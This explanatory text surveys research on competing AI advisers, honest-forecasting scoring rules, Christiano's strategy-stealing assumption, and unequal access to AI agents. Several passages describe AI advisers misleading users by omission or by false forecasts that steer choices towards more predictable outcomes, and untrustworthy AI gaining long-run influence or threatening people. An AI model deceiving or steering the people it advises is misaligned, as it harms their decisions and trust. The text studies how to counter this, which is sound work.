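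A naive listener takes what she hears at face value, so a single interested party can mislead her by leaving things out. Competition can protect her. For example, if a dealer's adviser tells her that a car has new tyres, a rival dealer's adviser can tell her that it has a faulty gearbox. This works only if, for every wrong decision she might make, someone would prefer the right one and can prove the facts that lead to it.

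This fails if both advisers gain from the same mistake. If both earn a commission whenever she buys a car, neither will mention that she could cheaply repair her old one. Firms that all profit from a hidden charge keep quiet about it for much the same reason. And if she can't check what the advisers say, she may end up with two persuasive stories.

### Advisers whose biases cancel out

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study AI advisers who may say anything, true or false. The user knows how each adviser tends to answer, so she can allow for its bias. Their main assumption is that some weighted average of the advisers' goals comes close to hers, even if no single adviser's goal does.

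Their example is a doctor whose AI advisers come from drug companies. Suppose there are three companies. Each adviser scores a drug by the patient's resulting health, from 0 to 1, and adds 0.3 if its own company makes the drug. Whichever drug the doctor picks, exactly one adviser adds the 0.3, so the average score is the patient's health plus 0.1. This average ranks the drugs just as the doctor would.

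Suppose also that any one adviser could tell her everything she needs to know. She then does as well in equilibrium as she would with a perfectly honest adviser:

1. If any adviser became fully honest, she would prescribe the best drug, whichever adviser it was.
2. In equilibrium, no adviser gains by becoming honest, so each is at least as satisfied with her current prescriptions as it would be with the best ones.
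3. The average of their goals is therefore at least as high under her current prescriptions.
4. That average matches her own goal, apart from a constant, so her current prescriptions must already be as good as the best ones.

If the average differs from her goal by up to ε, she can lose up to 2ε. This matters if the best treatment is no drug. No adviser gets a bonus for that choice, so the average of their goals overrates every drug by 0.1 compared with no drug. Subtracting 0.05 from the average leaves an error of 0.05 in either direction, so by the theorem she can lose up to 0.1. With thirty companies instead of three, the possible loss would fall to 0.01. But adding companies wouldn't help if every company gained whenever doctors prescribed more drugs of any kind.

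The theorem also assumes that all the advisers have the same information, that they don't collude, and that the user interprets their answers perfectly. The last assumption is hard for a weaker reasoner to meet. Collina and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for a version in which the user tries each adviser separately and then uses only the one that gives her the best results. This guarantee doesn't require that any single adviser can tell her everything. However, she has to measure her results accurately, and the participants in Project Deal couldn't tell which model had served them better.

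To test the main premise, the researchers had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, then repeated this with up to 100 rewordings of its instructions. A weighted combination of the reworded versions came much closer to the original judgements than any single version did. They found the same with film ratings and opinion polls. This is good evidence that averaging can cancel out accidental differences between models, but it doesn't show that averaging cancels out the commercial interests of AI companies.

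### Paying forecasters to be honest

An adviser can mislead someone even if it has no stake in her decision and is rewarded only for accuracy. Suppose a buyer wants a car that will last five years. Car A has a 50% chance of lasting that long and car B has a 25% chance. Her adviser's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happens, so scores closer to zero are better.

If the adviser is honest, she buys car A, and the adviser's expected score is −0.69. If the adviser says that car A has only a 20% chance, she buys car B, and the adviser's expected score rises to −0.56. The adviser does better by steering her towards the worse car because that car's future is easier to predict. Nobody catches the lie, since she never finds out how long car A would have lasted.

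*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) removes this motive by using two forecasters and rewarding each with its own score minus the other's. The buyer chooses whichever car gets the highest forecast from either one. In the table, both forecasters correctly give car B a 25% chance.

| Chance they give car A | She buys | First forecaster's expected reward | Second forecaster's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
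| Both say 50% | A | 0 | 0 |
| First says 20%, second says 50% | A | −0.22 | 0.22 |
| Both say 20% | B | 0 | 0 |

A forecaster no longer gains by steering her towards the more predictable car, because that raises both forecasters' scores equally. If both tell the same lie, either can gain 0.22 by switching to the truth, so lying together isn't an equilibrium. A forecaster who exaggerates car B's chances might get her to buy it, but would then score worse than an honest rival.

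Hudson proves that, among rules that treat all forecasters and outcomes alike, only a zero-sum competition can both give a decision-maker honest forecasts about the best option and ensure that she chooses it. Hudson assumes that the forecasters know the same true probabilities and care only about their rewards. A forecaster may lie again if a dealer offers it a bribe worth more than 0.22.

The experiments so far are small. In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained in competition became more accurate about all the options, and the simulated user's results kept improving. With ordinary training, the models learned to steer the user's choice, and the results stopped improving early. The competing forecasts can come from a single model, so this scheme wouldn't require a second company.

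### Can people copy what untrustworthy AI does?

Even if people had AI they could trust, they might still lose to rivals whose AI pursues its own goals and doesn't need to consult anyone. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) considers the opposing claim that, for any strategy an untrustworthy AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use an equivalent one and gain about as much influence. On this view, the people could decide later what to do with that influence.

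The name comes from an argument about games like noughts and crosses, in which both players want the same thing and an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too. Similarly, if people with trustworthy AI start with 99% of the world's resources, they could form 99 groups that each copy what the other 1% does, and they should keep about 99% on average. By the same reasoning, a side that starts with 1% can expect to keep only 1%.

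Christiano listed many ways the assumption could fail. Making an AI trustworthy is difficult and may leave it less capable than its rivals. People may care less about the distant future than an AI does and so invest less in influencing it, though Christiano thought this would put them at a disadvantage only once. People are also physically fragile, so an AI could threaten them in ways they couldn't threaten it. In the comments, Christiano added that people might hand their resources to an untrustworthy AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

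The researcher Wei Dai objected that people can't copy a strategy they don't understand. If a trustworthy AI defers to its user's judgement, it will also repeat the user's mistakes, and a rival AI can exploit them. Christiano replied that the user doesn't have to choose the strategy. She could tell the AI to make her money and keep her in control of it, instead of telling it to start a car company. Wei Dai answered that Christiano's case for the safety of such an AI had relied on much narrower instructions, like scheduling an appointment. A user can check less of the AI's work when her instructions are broader, so she has to trust her AI more if she wants to keep up with a stronger rival.

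### Unequal access

The assumption also offers little reassurance to someone whose AI is worse than her opponent's. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between differences in whether people can get an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. An insurer could have a thousand agents search for weaknesses in a claim while the customer has one agent defending it. Several weaker agents can sometimes outperform a better one, but running many copies of the same agent adds little.

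Agents could also reduce inequality by giving ordinary people the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants, as Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*. But a business can refuse to deal with a customer's agent. Amazon and WhatsApp restrict automated access in their terms of service, and American law gives platforms a lot of freedom to block it. Pattison and colleagues argue that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent that identifies itself, and that platforms should restrict such agents only to prevent specific harms.

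Sharp and colleagues discuss *universal basic agency*, the idea that everyone is entitled to a useful agent, even if other people have better ones. A government could provide the agent itself or subsidise private ones. A single public provider might lock people in and weaken competition, while capping the most powerful agents instead could hold back innovation. People with a basic agent can also still be at a disadvantage against people with better ones. Everyone in Project Deal had an agent, but the people with the smaller model got worse prices.

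A marketplace could narrow that gap by matching agents of similar ability, or by running both sides on the same model. In Project Deal, buyers with Haiku paid sellers with Opus an average of $24.18, while buyers with Opus paid them $18.63. This difference suggests matching could matter, although some of it may come from what the buyers bought. Matching wouldn't make the two sides equally informed. In the simulations by Zhu and colleagues, the seller's agent still knew the wholesale cost when both sides used the same model.

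The stronger side would also have to accept being evenly matched. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) treats the choice of an agent as itself a game. In its invented example, two firms bargain over a contract. Each can use a cheap or an expensive model, and the second can add a tool that looks up market prices to gain bargaining power.

| Choice of agents | First firm gets | Second firm gets | Total |
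|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice: both use cheap models, and the second adds the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Both use expensive models without the tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| The platform bans the tool, and both use cheap models | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Both firms would prefer the second row to the first, but neither can rely on the other to choose an expensive model. The ban produces the largest total and helps the firm that had no tool. The other firm ends up slightly worse off than with a free choice, so it would have a reason to move to a platform that allows the tool.
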